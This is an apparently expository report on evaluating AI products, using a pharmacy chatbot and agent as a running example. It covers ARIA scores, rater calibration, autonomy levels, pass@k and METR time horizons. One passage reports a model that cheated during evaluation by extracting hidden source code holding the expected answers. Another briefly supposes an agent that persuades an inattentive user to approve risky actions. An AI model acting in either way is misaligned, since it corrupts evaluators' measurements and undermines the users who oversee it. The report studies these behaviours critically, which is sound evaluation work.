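They looked for papers that criticise benchmarks, so their review can show what kinds of fault occur but not how common they are. According to one paper they cite, only four of 24 leading benchmarks for language models came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten involved repeated runs or a report of statistical significance. In *Who is Responsible?*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) found many benchmarks for bias and toxic language but few for privacy or for failures of whole systems that use tools.

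Weidinger and colleagues reach a similar view by comparing AI with medicines, cars and aircraft rather than by measuring anything new. They argue that evaluation made those products safer because it tracked real dangers, testers kept revising what they measured, and public institutions paid for it. Work on car safety focused first on drivers' errors, then on how well cars withstand a crash, and later, in Europe, on pedestrians and cyclists as well. In their example of misinformation from language models, a benchmark can check whether a text is accurate, but it takes a study with people to find out whether they believe it, and a study of the wider system to find out how it spreads. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because chatbots are so open-ended.

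Mondal and Bhardwaj argue from cases. They collected 28 from education, healthcare, software and law in which a system did well on some measure and badly on what mattered, and they see three recurring failures:

- A convenient measure replaces the goal. In one study, about 40% of the code completions from GitHub's Copilot contained a known type of security weakness, and the usual tests of whether code works did not reveal it.
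- A short-term result passes for a lasting one. Students may finish more assignments with a chatbot's help without being able to do the work alone.
- An average hides a group that does badly, as in the example of Black patients.

Their alternative is to measure *utility*, the change in what a person can do:

U = C_after − C_before.

C is a list of measurements, so a gain on one can't hide a loss on another. For the pharmacy chain, C might include whether customers can state the right dose and whether they know which other products contain the same drug.

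The cases show a gap between scores and usefulness in several fields, but not how often it occurs, because Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for failures and don't explain how they chose the cases. Some cases, such as false alarms from heart monitors, don't involve generative AI at all. The paper also contains careless inconsistencies. Mondal and Bhardwaj give the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24, and they write in the introduction that a hospital's sepsis model missed 67% of cases but describe its performance in the same outside test as "high or reasonable" in a table. The individual cases are therefore better evidence than the total, since readers can trace them to the original studies.

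Mondal and Bhardwaj agree that harder and fresher benchmarks would help, but argue that these can't replace a different kind of evaluation, because making a test harder doesn't turn the cost of care into a measure of illness. They conclude that where a product can do real harm, a good score is necessary but not sufficient.

### What counts as qualitative evaluation

In *qualitative evaluation*, people judge what a system does and why, following a written procedure that someone else could repeat. They report findings and not only a score, and they give the evidence for each finding so that a reader can disagree with them about a particular conversation.

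Human grading does not necessarily meet this definition. If a pharmacist marks 500 answers and reports only that 94% were correct, she has produced a number, just as a model judge would. She would add a qualitative finding, and give the engineers a specific problem to fix, by also reporting that most of the errors came after the chatbot accepted a customer's wrong self-diagnosis and listing those conversations.

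Informal testing does not meet this standard either. A manager who chats with the product for an afternoon and is impressed has used human judgement, but had no set question, kept no record and left colleagues no way to check the conclusion.

Other definitions are looser. Eriksson and colleagues call a benchmark qualitative whenever people take part directly, which would include the pharmacist's 94%. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) defines qualitative measurement by its data, which are descriptions from observations, interviews, focus groups and open-ended survey questions. Someone still has to draw a conclusion from these descriptions.

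### A procedure that others can check

For the pharmacy's chatbot, a sound qualitative evaluation could go as follows.

1. Write down the question before anyone reads a conversation. "Is the chatbot good?" is too vague. "Does it find out what it needs to know before it gives a dose?" is something a pharmacist can answer from a transcript.
2. Select the cases by a stated rule. The tester might take 30 conversations at random from a trial and add 30 about children, pregnancy and overdoses, where mistakes do most harm. She should keep the two groups apart, because only the random group can indicate how common a problem is.
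3. Use several qualified judges. Three pharmacists, including one from outside the company, read every conversation separately, without knowing which version of the chatbot produced it.
4. Record the reasons. Each judge copies out the passage that led to the verdict and explains what a competent pharmacist would have done instead.
5. Settle disagreements by a rule written in advance. The judges might first discuss each disputed case and correct plain oversights. If one of them still sees a risk of serious harm, the case goes to a senior clinician, and the final report includes the dissenting opinion.

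The judges should keep a record of their original verdicts even if they later change their minds. Otherwise nobody can tell whether three people saw the same fault independently or one person persuaded the other two. They can use the same procedure to examine how far the chatbot acts on its own and how well it explains itself.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

The meal planner and the television product described earlier came from ARIA 0.1, a pilot in which NIST combined preset prompts, red teaming and field testing. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the pilot's report, November 2025).

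Each of the three scenarios was a harmless stand-in for something more serious. In TV Spoilers, plot twists stood for private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, dietary needs stood for the risks of tailoring answers to a person, such as harmful bias. Pathfinder, a travel planner, tested whether a product would confidently state falsehoods. A product broke its rules, which NIST calls *guardrails*, if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

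NIST tested the products at three levels. For Pathfinder, model testing used five preset prompts about a trip to Baltimore, one of which added a friend in a wheelchair. Red teamers tried to get false travel advice, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers planned a trip of their own, then explained how likely they were to go.

Seven annotators then examined 508 dialogues and made 1,582 annotations. Of these, 964 concerned risks and broken guardrails, and 391 concerned usefulness. The rest covered the course of the conversation, the quality of the content, and whether the product came across as confident, persuasive or evasive.

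NIST combined the results in its Contextual Robustness Index. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe the calculation, which works upwards from single judgements:

1. Convert every annotation and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
2. Combine the answers to each question into one score.
3. Combine those scores into one for the annotators and one for the testers. Preset prompts have no human testers, so they get only the first.
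4. Average the two to get a score for the level.
5. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

In Pathfinder's red teaming, the annotators' score was 3.52 and the testers' was 2.24, for an average of 2.88. NIST published scores for three of the applications.

| Level | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (preset prompts) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
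| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each column is for a different application doing a different task, and NIST warns that comparisons between them are not meaningful. So the meal planner's score of 6.30 does not mean it is riskier than the travel planner.

Comparing the levels within a column is more informative. Preset prompts made the travel planner, Pathfinder, look safer than either group of people did, and made Meal Planner look riskier. This might be because the levels did not all use the same questions, but the pattern holds for the five questions that annotators answered at every level, which average 0.7, 3.0 and 2.1 for Pathfinder and 6.3, 3.4 and 2.8 for Meal Planner. A company therefore can't correct for preset prompts by assuming they are always too easy or always too hard.

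Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the product may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the prompts may have been unlike real requests. The wording of the prompts gives some support to the last two. Several prompts make sense only as replies, such as one that begins "Actually, this is what I meant", and a product that received them one at a time would have had no earlier conversation to refer to. Someone could probably identify the reason in an hour by reading the eight answers, but not by analyzing the scores further.

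Greenberg and colleagues drew on small samples of 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions, and their index does not yet include a margin of error. NIST had said in its *evaluation plan* that the pilot would be much smaller than the first full evaluation.

Some of the detailed scores also look odd. On superfluous information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three different products are unlikely to perform so similarly. The category that includes this question had only 65 annotations across all the dialogues, so the scores may reflect the scoring method more than the products.

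By the definition above, the index on its own is closer to human grading than to qualitative evaluation, because it reduces the annotators' judgements to numbers. Unlike with an ordinary score, though, a reader can trace the index back to its component scores and the dialogues behind them. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from scores of 9.00 for basic functioning, 7.00 for response quality, 5.33 for broken guardrails, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for a second question about usefulness. An engineer would start with the 9.00 and read the dialogues that produced it.

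### What calibration changed

Judges given the same instructions can still apply them differently. *Calibration* brings them to a common standard, usually by having them compare verdicts on the same cases and agree on how to read the instructions. NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, a set of workshop slides, describes a process in which annotators train, apply a written scheme, and then give feedback and calibrate. A second round of review checks the quality of their work.

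The pilot's report gives the verdicts on one question, whether a product had violated a guardrail, before and after calibration.

| Verdict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No verdict, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Before calibration, a third of the judgements contained no firm verdict. Afterwards, every remaining judgement was a yes or a no. Among the firm verdicts, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18%. A single product with these results and a 20% limit on violations would have failed before calibration and passed afterwards, with no change to the product.

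The counts can't establish that the annotators had been too strict and that calibration corrected them, because the totals differ. There were 964 judgements on 508 dialogues, so many dialogues must have had more than one, and calibration may have merged them. But there are only 267 calibrated verdicts, about half the number of dialogues, so some dialogues probably have none. If those were the hardest ones, the 18% could be too low. A table showing how many "violation" verdicts became "no violation", and why, would have been more useful than the two sets of totals.

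Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, because a confident senior pharmacist may talk two colleagues out of a justified worry.

### When judges disagree

Schwartz and colleagues concede that specialists can reach very different conclusions about the risks of the same system, and that a company might abandon a product over a risk that isn't real. A critic could say such judgements are only opinions.

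The tester can at least measure the problem. Suppose two pharmacists each read 100 conversations and flag ten as unsafe, but only five of the ten are the same. They agree on those five and on 85 safe ones, or 90% of the total. That sounds good, but two people who each flagged ten at random would agree on about 82%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

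If judges agree 90% of the time and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When failures are rare, raw agreement is almost always high, so a company that reports only the 90% makes its judges look more consistent than they are.

How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes some disagreement to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrative errors, which researchers can generally resolve. If one pharmacist flags a recommendation of ibuprofen because the customer had mentioned asthma, and the other missed the word, a short conversation settles the disagreement.

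Other disagreements between judges are themselves findings. Two careful pharmacists may differ over whether "see a doctor if you are worried" is enough for the parent of a feverish baby. They disagree about what the product ought to do, and the company has to decide that before it can write a test. Averaging scores hides such disagreements. Risk scores of 0, 0 and 10 from three judges have the same average as 3, 3 and 4, but in the first case one judge has seen something that alarmed her, and her reasons matter more than the average.

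Mondal and Bhardwaj respond differently to the objection that qualitative evaluation is subjective. They argue that whoever designs a benchmark also decides what matters, but usually without saying so, which makes the choice harder to challenge. This is a good argument for writing the question down in advance, but it doesn't make the judges' verdicts more consistent.

In ARIA, ordinary users and experts also disagreed. Field testers rated the meal planner's risk at 2.03, while annotators rated it at 3.56. For the television product, the testers' score was 5.00 and the annotators' was 3.58. Users can best judge whether a product is tiresome to use, but they may not notice a missing allergy warning, so neither score can replace the other.

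### Few cases, and findings that are hard to enforce

Sixty conversations are far fewer than the thousands needed to estimate a failure rate. If they were all chosen at random, the pharmacists would have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once if it affects 5% of conversations, but only a 26% chance if it affects 0.5%. Choosing risky cases on purpose improves these chances.

Sixty conversations may still be enough to discover a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. One clear example proves that the failure can happen, and an explanation of why it happened often suggests where else to look. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a model that writes working code, but programmers often misunderstand and misapply that code. Testing whether the code runs would not reveal this problem, but once someone notices it, testers can add a measure of how easy the code is to read.

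The objection about comparison and enforcement is harder to answer. A regulator can set a maximum failure rate, and a buyer can choose between scores of 85 and 90, but neither can do much with two sets of pharmacists' comments in different formats. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not designed for oversight, reporting or certification. In September 2026 NIST published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA evaluation, so future ones may at least be more alike.

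However, a regulator could enforce the procedure instead of the result. It could require a company to have independent pharmacists examine the chatbot, to publish the question and the rule for choosing cases, and to answer every serious finding in writing. Inspectors can check these steps more easily than they can check whether the company chose sympathetic judges, which is one reason to include someone from outside.

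### The case for numbers

The time required is another reason not to rely on judgement alone. If each of three pharmacists spends ten minutes on each of 60 conversations, the work takes 30 hours. The pharmacy chain can spare that time before a launch, but not every time someone edits the chatbot's instructions. Schwartz and colleagues describe gathering this kind of detail as slow and hard to scale. They add that automating it can lose the detail, and also the awareness that anything is missing.

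Benchmark scores are also better for detecting change. Suppose an update doubles the rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 4%. If the pharmacists read 60 conversations before the update and 60 after it, they would expect to find about one unsafe answer and then two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. If the tester ran 3,000 independent questions each time, she would expect about 60 and then 120, and would almost certainly detect the increase.

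Human judges have weaknesses that counting errors can expose. They may think a fluent answer is more accurate than it is. One shocking conversation is easier to remember than fifty dull mistakes, and a committee that has just read it may reject a product that is safer than the one already in use. A fixed scoring rule may set a bad standard, but it applies the same standard to every answer.

Shared tests also let people who don't trust each other check the same claim. Schwartz and colleagues credit NIST's long use of common tasks, data and measures with making results reproducible and reducing everyone's costs. They call benchmarks invaluable while a model is in development. Weidinger and colleagues also accept that benchmarks and public rankings gave researchers common goals. Better statistics are often the remedy for a badly run benchmark, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance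 to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* describes NIST's attempt to provide them.

The two methods work best when alternated. Suppose the pharmacists notice that the chatbot twice recommended ibuprofen without asking about asthma. The tester then writes 300 questions in which asthma matters and finds that the chatbot fails to ask in 40 of them. Engineers change the instructions, and she tests the chatbot on 300 new questions, because the engineers have seen the first set. If the failures drop to two, the pharmacists read those two and a sample of the answers that passed, in case the chatbot now asks about asthma but ignores the reply.

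## Evaluating autonomy: how far the system acts without a person

The pharmacy's chatbot only writes text, so nothing happens until a customer reads its advice and acts on it. The chain now plans an assistant that can also send emails and make purchases. It could request a repeat prescription from a doctor's surgery, order a customer's usual hay fever tablets and pay with her saved card. Developers use the term *agent* for software like this, which connects a model to tools so that it can take actions.

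### What autonomy means

*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that it is a design choice, separate from *capability*, which is what the system can do. The same model could pay for the tablets by itself or ask before every payment. A system can also be very autonomous without being able to do much. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs constantly in the background, unsupervised. The chain therefore can't tell from a high benchmark score how much the assistant will do on its own.

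Some ethics guidelines use "autonomy" to mean the user's control over her own choices, rather than how far the system acts without a person. A pharmacy chatbot that takes no actions could still reduce that control by steering every customer towards the chain's own brand without saying so. An assistant that renews a prescription every month without asking leaves the customer in control if she set that rule herself and can cancel it at any time.

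### Five levels

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | The assistant reordering tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The customer fills in the order and asks for suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The assistant drafts an order, and the customer edits it |
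| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The assistant asks what she needs and revises the order when she objects |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs approval | The assistant chooses the tablets and asks her to confirm the payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The assistant orders and pays, and she finds the purchase in a log |

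The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for a pharmacy. At level 3, the assistant might ask whether the customer takes any other medicines. At level 4, it shows her a finished order and a button to approve it. She can still refuse, but the assistant hasn't asked about other medicines that would make the order wrong.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. A level is only a rough guide to risk. Feng and colleagues conclude that a level 5 agent that earns money by itself poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same.

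*Defining AI Agents* (2026) takes another scale from Morris and others (2023). This scale names the AI's role rather than the user's. Its second level is "AI as a consultant", which has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it. Its third is "AI as a collaborator", an equal partner, and its fifth is "AI as an agent", which is fully autonomous. "Consultant" therefore means nearly opposite things on the two scales, because the person leads at that level on this scale and the agent leads on the other. A company that promises regulators a "consultant-level" product should say which scale it means.

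The tester should give a level of autonomy to each kind of action, because a single level for the whole product is too coarse. The pharmacy's assistant might work at level 2 when it writes to a doctor and at level 5 when it reorders plasters for under £10.

### When the wording changes an action

A customer writes, "Sort out my tablets before Friday," and the assistant emails her surgery for a repeat prescription. When she words the request as "Can you get my tablets sorted by Friday?", it buys a similar product without a prescription. If a chatbot had only suggested these actions, she could have ignored the worse one. An agent may already have spent her money or told her surgery something she didn't mean to share. The agent's model may be no more sensitive to wording than the chatbot's, but the customer can't review its output before it acts.

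Wording also matters at more points in the task, because each email, search result and note that the agent produces or receives becomes part of the prompt for its next step. A small difference early on can change what the agent does later. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures three kinds of consistency when an agent repeats a task: whether it gets the same outcome, takes similar actions in a similar order, and uses similar amounts of computing and money. A test that checked only outcomes would pass two runs in which the right tablets arrived, even if the assistant had emailed the customer's medical history to a supplier in one of them.

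### How errors build up over many steps

Dijkstra's formula for programs with many components also applies to an agent's steps if the steps are independent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99^50).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

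To finish 99% of 50-step tasks without an error, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

Real steps are rarely independent. Errors often share a cause, which makes the formula too pessimistic. In an extreme case, an agent misunderstands one request in a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its average success per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of tasks rather than the 61% given by the formula. The formula can also be too optimistic, because later steps may be harder as the record of earlier ones grows longer and more confusing. If success per step is 99% for the first 25 steps and 97% for the last 25, the agent completes only 36% of tasks.

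An agent that notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.2% per step instead of 1%, and it completes about 90% of 50-step tasks. But it can't repair every mistake. It can take the wrong tablets out of a shopping basket, but it can't recall an email. If three of the 50 steps are irreversible and the agent repairs 80% of its errors on the other 47, it completes 88% of tasks and makes an irreversible error in 3%. A person who checked only those three steps and caught 80% of the errors would reduce that 3% to 0.6%. Checking all 50 steps would take her far longer, and she would probably check each one less carefully.

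### Questions to put to a product

These calculations require knowing which steps are irreversible and who checks them, which a success rate doesn't show. The following written questions could guide a qualitative evaluation of the assistant, with several judges and a stated rule for choosing cases.

1. *What may it do unasked?* The tester lists everything the assistant has permission to do, including things nobody expects it to do. If it needs to send emails but can also read the customer's whole inbox, that is a finding. She then asks questions that call for no action, such as "What's good for a sore throat?", and checks whether it buys anything.
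2. *Which actions can nobody undo?* The chain can refund a payment, but not if the customer has already taken the tablets. Some actions become reversible with a small change in design, such as holding each email for ten minutes before it goes out.
3. *Where does a person approve, and what enforces it?* An instruction to "ask before paying" is only text in a prompt, and models follow differently worded instructions at very different rates, as the word-count experiment by Zhan and others found. A payment system that rejects any order without the customer's confirmation does not depend on the model's reading of a sentence.
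4. *Does that person have the time and knowledge to object?* A screen reading "Approve order, £14.20?" gives her nothing to judge except the price. She needs to see that both of the products in the basket contain paracetamol.
5. *What does it do when an instruction is ambiguous?* A customer who has bought two kinds of tablet asks for "the usual". The assistant could ask which she means, guess, or do nothing. The tester tries several wordings and reads the conversations to see where it asks.

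The last two questions are in tension. An assistant that asks the customer to confirm every action is safer in theory, but a customer who has confirmed forty harmless orders may confirm the next one without reading it. Feng and colleagues also doubt that an agent can reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval, so the chain should probably list those actions itself.

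Feng and colleagues propose a more numerical method, which they call *assisted evaluation*. The tester chooses a success rate, T, and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches T, it is at level 5. If not, she runs the tasks again and answers its requests for approval, as a level 4 user would. If it still falls short, she adds advice and then collaboration until it reaches T. A log of what she did determines the level. Because this can take five rounds, they suggest starting from the level the tester expects.

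The method captures some features of the design. If the payment system blocks every unapproved order, the agent can't finish alone and won't reach level 5. But the method also mixes autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep apart. A better model needs less help, so switching models could raise the assistant's level even if its permissions stayed the same. T also doesn't measure harm. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks could leave the rest unfinished or send money to the wrong people.

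They would like an independent body to check such evidence and issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate. This is sensible, but a product that changes every month would need frequent renewals.

### Whether human approval catches errors

Companies often answer worries about autonomy by promising that a person will approve anything important. The protection depends on the share of errors that people notice. If the assistant gets 2% of orders wrong and customers catch 60% of those, 0.8% of all orders go through with errors. If customers approve orders without looking, the figure stays at 2%, and the company can blame customers for errors they approved.

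Feng and colleagues call this *rubber-stamping* and leave open how to prevent it. They also suggest that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance even at its lowest level of autonomy, where the system carries out a single task. Human involvement can also make the result worse. Feng and colleagues suggest this might happen when the information is too complex for the user to follow, so that her corrections introduce new errors.

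The available figures bear on the question only indirectly. In NIST's pilot, ordinary users rated the meal planner's risk lower than trained annotators did, which is consistent with users missing faults, but the users weren't asked to approve anything. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This suggests that people who supervise agents do step in, but these supervisors were researchers working in their own field, and a count of interventions doesn't measure how many errors they overlooked.

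The pharmacy chain can measure this directly by planting errors. In a trial with dummy accounts, it might ask 1,000 customers to each approve a series of orders, and hide one wrong order in the series for 50 of them. If 30 of the 50 reject the wrong order, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The chain should also count correct orders that customers reject. The trial will probably overstate how well the approval step works, because people in a trial know someone is studying them, and because real errors may be so rare that customers stop looking for them.

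A person's check and the model's own check may fail on the same cases. If two products have nearly identical names, the model may pick the wrong one and the customer may not notice the difference. Multiplying the two error rates would then greatly underestimate how often both checks fail.

### Success when an agent repeats a task

Not everyone would agree that autonomy needs this much judgement. Researchers have developed ways to measure how dependably agents work alone, and two quantities appear often. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

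pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass^k = pᵏ.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. In three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time (pass^3). Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several versions of the code and keep one that works. Pass^k is more suitable for the pharmacy's assistant, because a customer can't discard two wrong purchases and keep the right one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly treats the average success rate as a measure of capability and success on every run as a measure of reliability.

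The gap between completing a task at least once and completing it every time can be very large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, but succeeded in all 20 runs on only 17.6%, a measure called pass^20. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 46.9%.

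Astra's average success rate on a single run was 58.3%, only fifth among the models. If every task had been equally hard for it, its chance of 20 successes in a row would have been about 1 in 50,000. It did far better than that because it succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others. A company can find out which tasks such a model does reliably and leave the rest to people. Erratic success, like Kimi-K3's, is harder to manage because one success is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

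These pass^20 figures are slightly too high because the researchers raised each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs contributes 36% instead of zero. GPT-5.2's pass^20 was 11.8%, but the model succeeded on all 20 runs for only 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The more important limit for a product is that repeating a task, like repeating a prompt, measures chance variation but not the effect of customers rewording the task.

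Researchers can score whether an agent holds back when it should, as well as whether it succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents doing data analysis in several stages correctly choose when to go ahead, change course or stop. With three attempts per task, GLM-5.3-Flash made the right decision at least once on 54% of the tasks where it should have gone ahead, and every time on 31%. It was never right on the 18 tasks that called for a change of course. In the group of tasks with the poorest results, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right three times out of three. The question about ambiguous instructions can therefore be at least partly answered by measurement, provided someone first decides what the agent should do in each case.

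### How long a task an agent can complete

The best-known measure of agents is the *time horizon* published by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each agent on every task six times. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the time t that a person needs. In a simple form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

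where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task in human working time, not how long an agent can act alone. The agent usually finishes much sooner than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

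A 50% success rate is also far too low for an agent that spends a customer's money. If b were 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of three hours at 80% and about seven minutes at 99%. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% but not for 99%, because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Recent horizons are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that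 a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely changed how fast they double. Equal ratios between horizons don't represent equal progress either. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. People had to review suspicious runs to establish this, and the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. The cheating may be more informative than the horizon for anyone deciding how much freedom to give an agent.

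METR updated its measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the update, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

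### Evidence from real work

Results from workplaces are more modest than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), examines the company's own use of coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing that report, says agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. An average across the checks and the coding tasks would be a poor guide to how closely to supervise either.

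Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with projections from benchmarks. One projection for the start of September gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This was 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's internal work, which implies an internal estimate of about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because staff may give agents unclear or impossible tasks, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. But customers' requests resemble the staff's tasks more than METR's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six of the strongest models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

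Autonomy can be measured partly by counting, as in the figure that more than half of longer tasks needed an intervention. A company should count approvals, corrections and irreversible actions. But in these counts, confirming a file name has the same weight as stopping a payment to the wrong account. Someone has to read the logs to tell these apart, and to find out whether the agent would have gone ahead if the person had said nothing.

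## Evaluating transparency and explainability

A log can show that the pharmacy's assistant bought the wrong tablets, but not why it chose them or whether the company already knew about such mistakes. *Transparency* is how much a company tells developers, users and inspectors about a system, its limits and its tests. *Explainability* is how well someone can give the true reasons for a particular output in terms people understand.

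A product can be transparent without being explainable, or the reverse. Suppose a developer publishes its training data, the model's billions of parameters and every test result. When a customer asks why the chatbot told her to avoid ibuprofen, nobody can work out the reason from the parameters. A rival publishes nothing, but its chatbot adds two clear sentences of explanation to every answer. Its customers may feel better informed, although they can't tell whether the explanation is true.

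*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) treats explainability as one part of transparency. An evaluator should still assess them separately, because she can check transparency by reading what a company has published but needs an experiment to check an explanation.

### What a company can disclose, and to whom

| Disclosure | What a reader can do with it | Who needs it most |
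|---|---|---|
| Training data | Check whether it contained the test questions | Outside evaluators |
| Known limits | Decide when to ask a pharmacist instead | Customers |
| Test prompts and their rewordings | Repeat the test, and try other wordings | Outside evaluators and companies building on the model |
| Number of runs per prompt | Tell a steady answer from a lucky one | Outside evaluators and companies building on the model |
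| Scoring rule | See whether harmless differences in format counted as errors | Outside evaluators |
| Model version and settings | Check that the company tested the product it sells | Buyers and regulators |

Few customers will read a test report, so they need a sentence or two of explanation where they type their question. This should include a warning that the answer may change if they ask again. A committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration has recommended such a warning for medical devices.

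Outside evaluators need the exact wording of the tests. Suppose a pharmacy chain announces that its chatbot answered 96% of 500 dose questions correctly. An outsider cannot check this claim from the percentage alone. If she has the prompts, she can rerun the test, write five new wordings of each question and see whether the score holds. She can also judge whether the questions sound like ones customers would ask, and whether the company's rewordings kept the meaning or changed it by dropping a word such as "healthy".

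An evaluator should ask how many wordings the company tried before it chose one. Suppose it tried 12 equally good versions of its instructions, and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about two points. The best score would then be about 3.3 points above the average. A company that published only that score would overstate its product's accuracy, even if it reported the score correctly.

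Faghih and colleagues use a reporting format that companies could copy. For each model, they report accuracy on the original wording and the share of questions the model answers correctly in every wording. They also report how often rewording made a right answer wrong and how often it made a wrong answer right.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of disclosure is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, on topics from training data to whistleblower protection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition and the two before it.

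| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled six |

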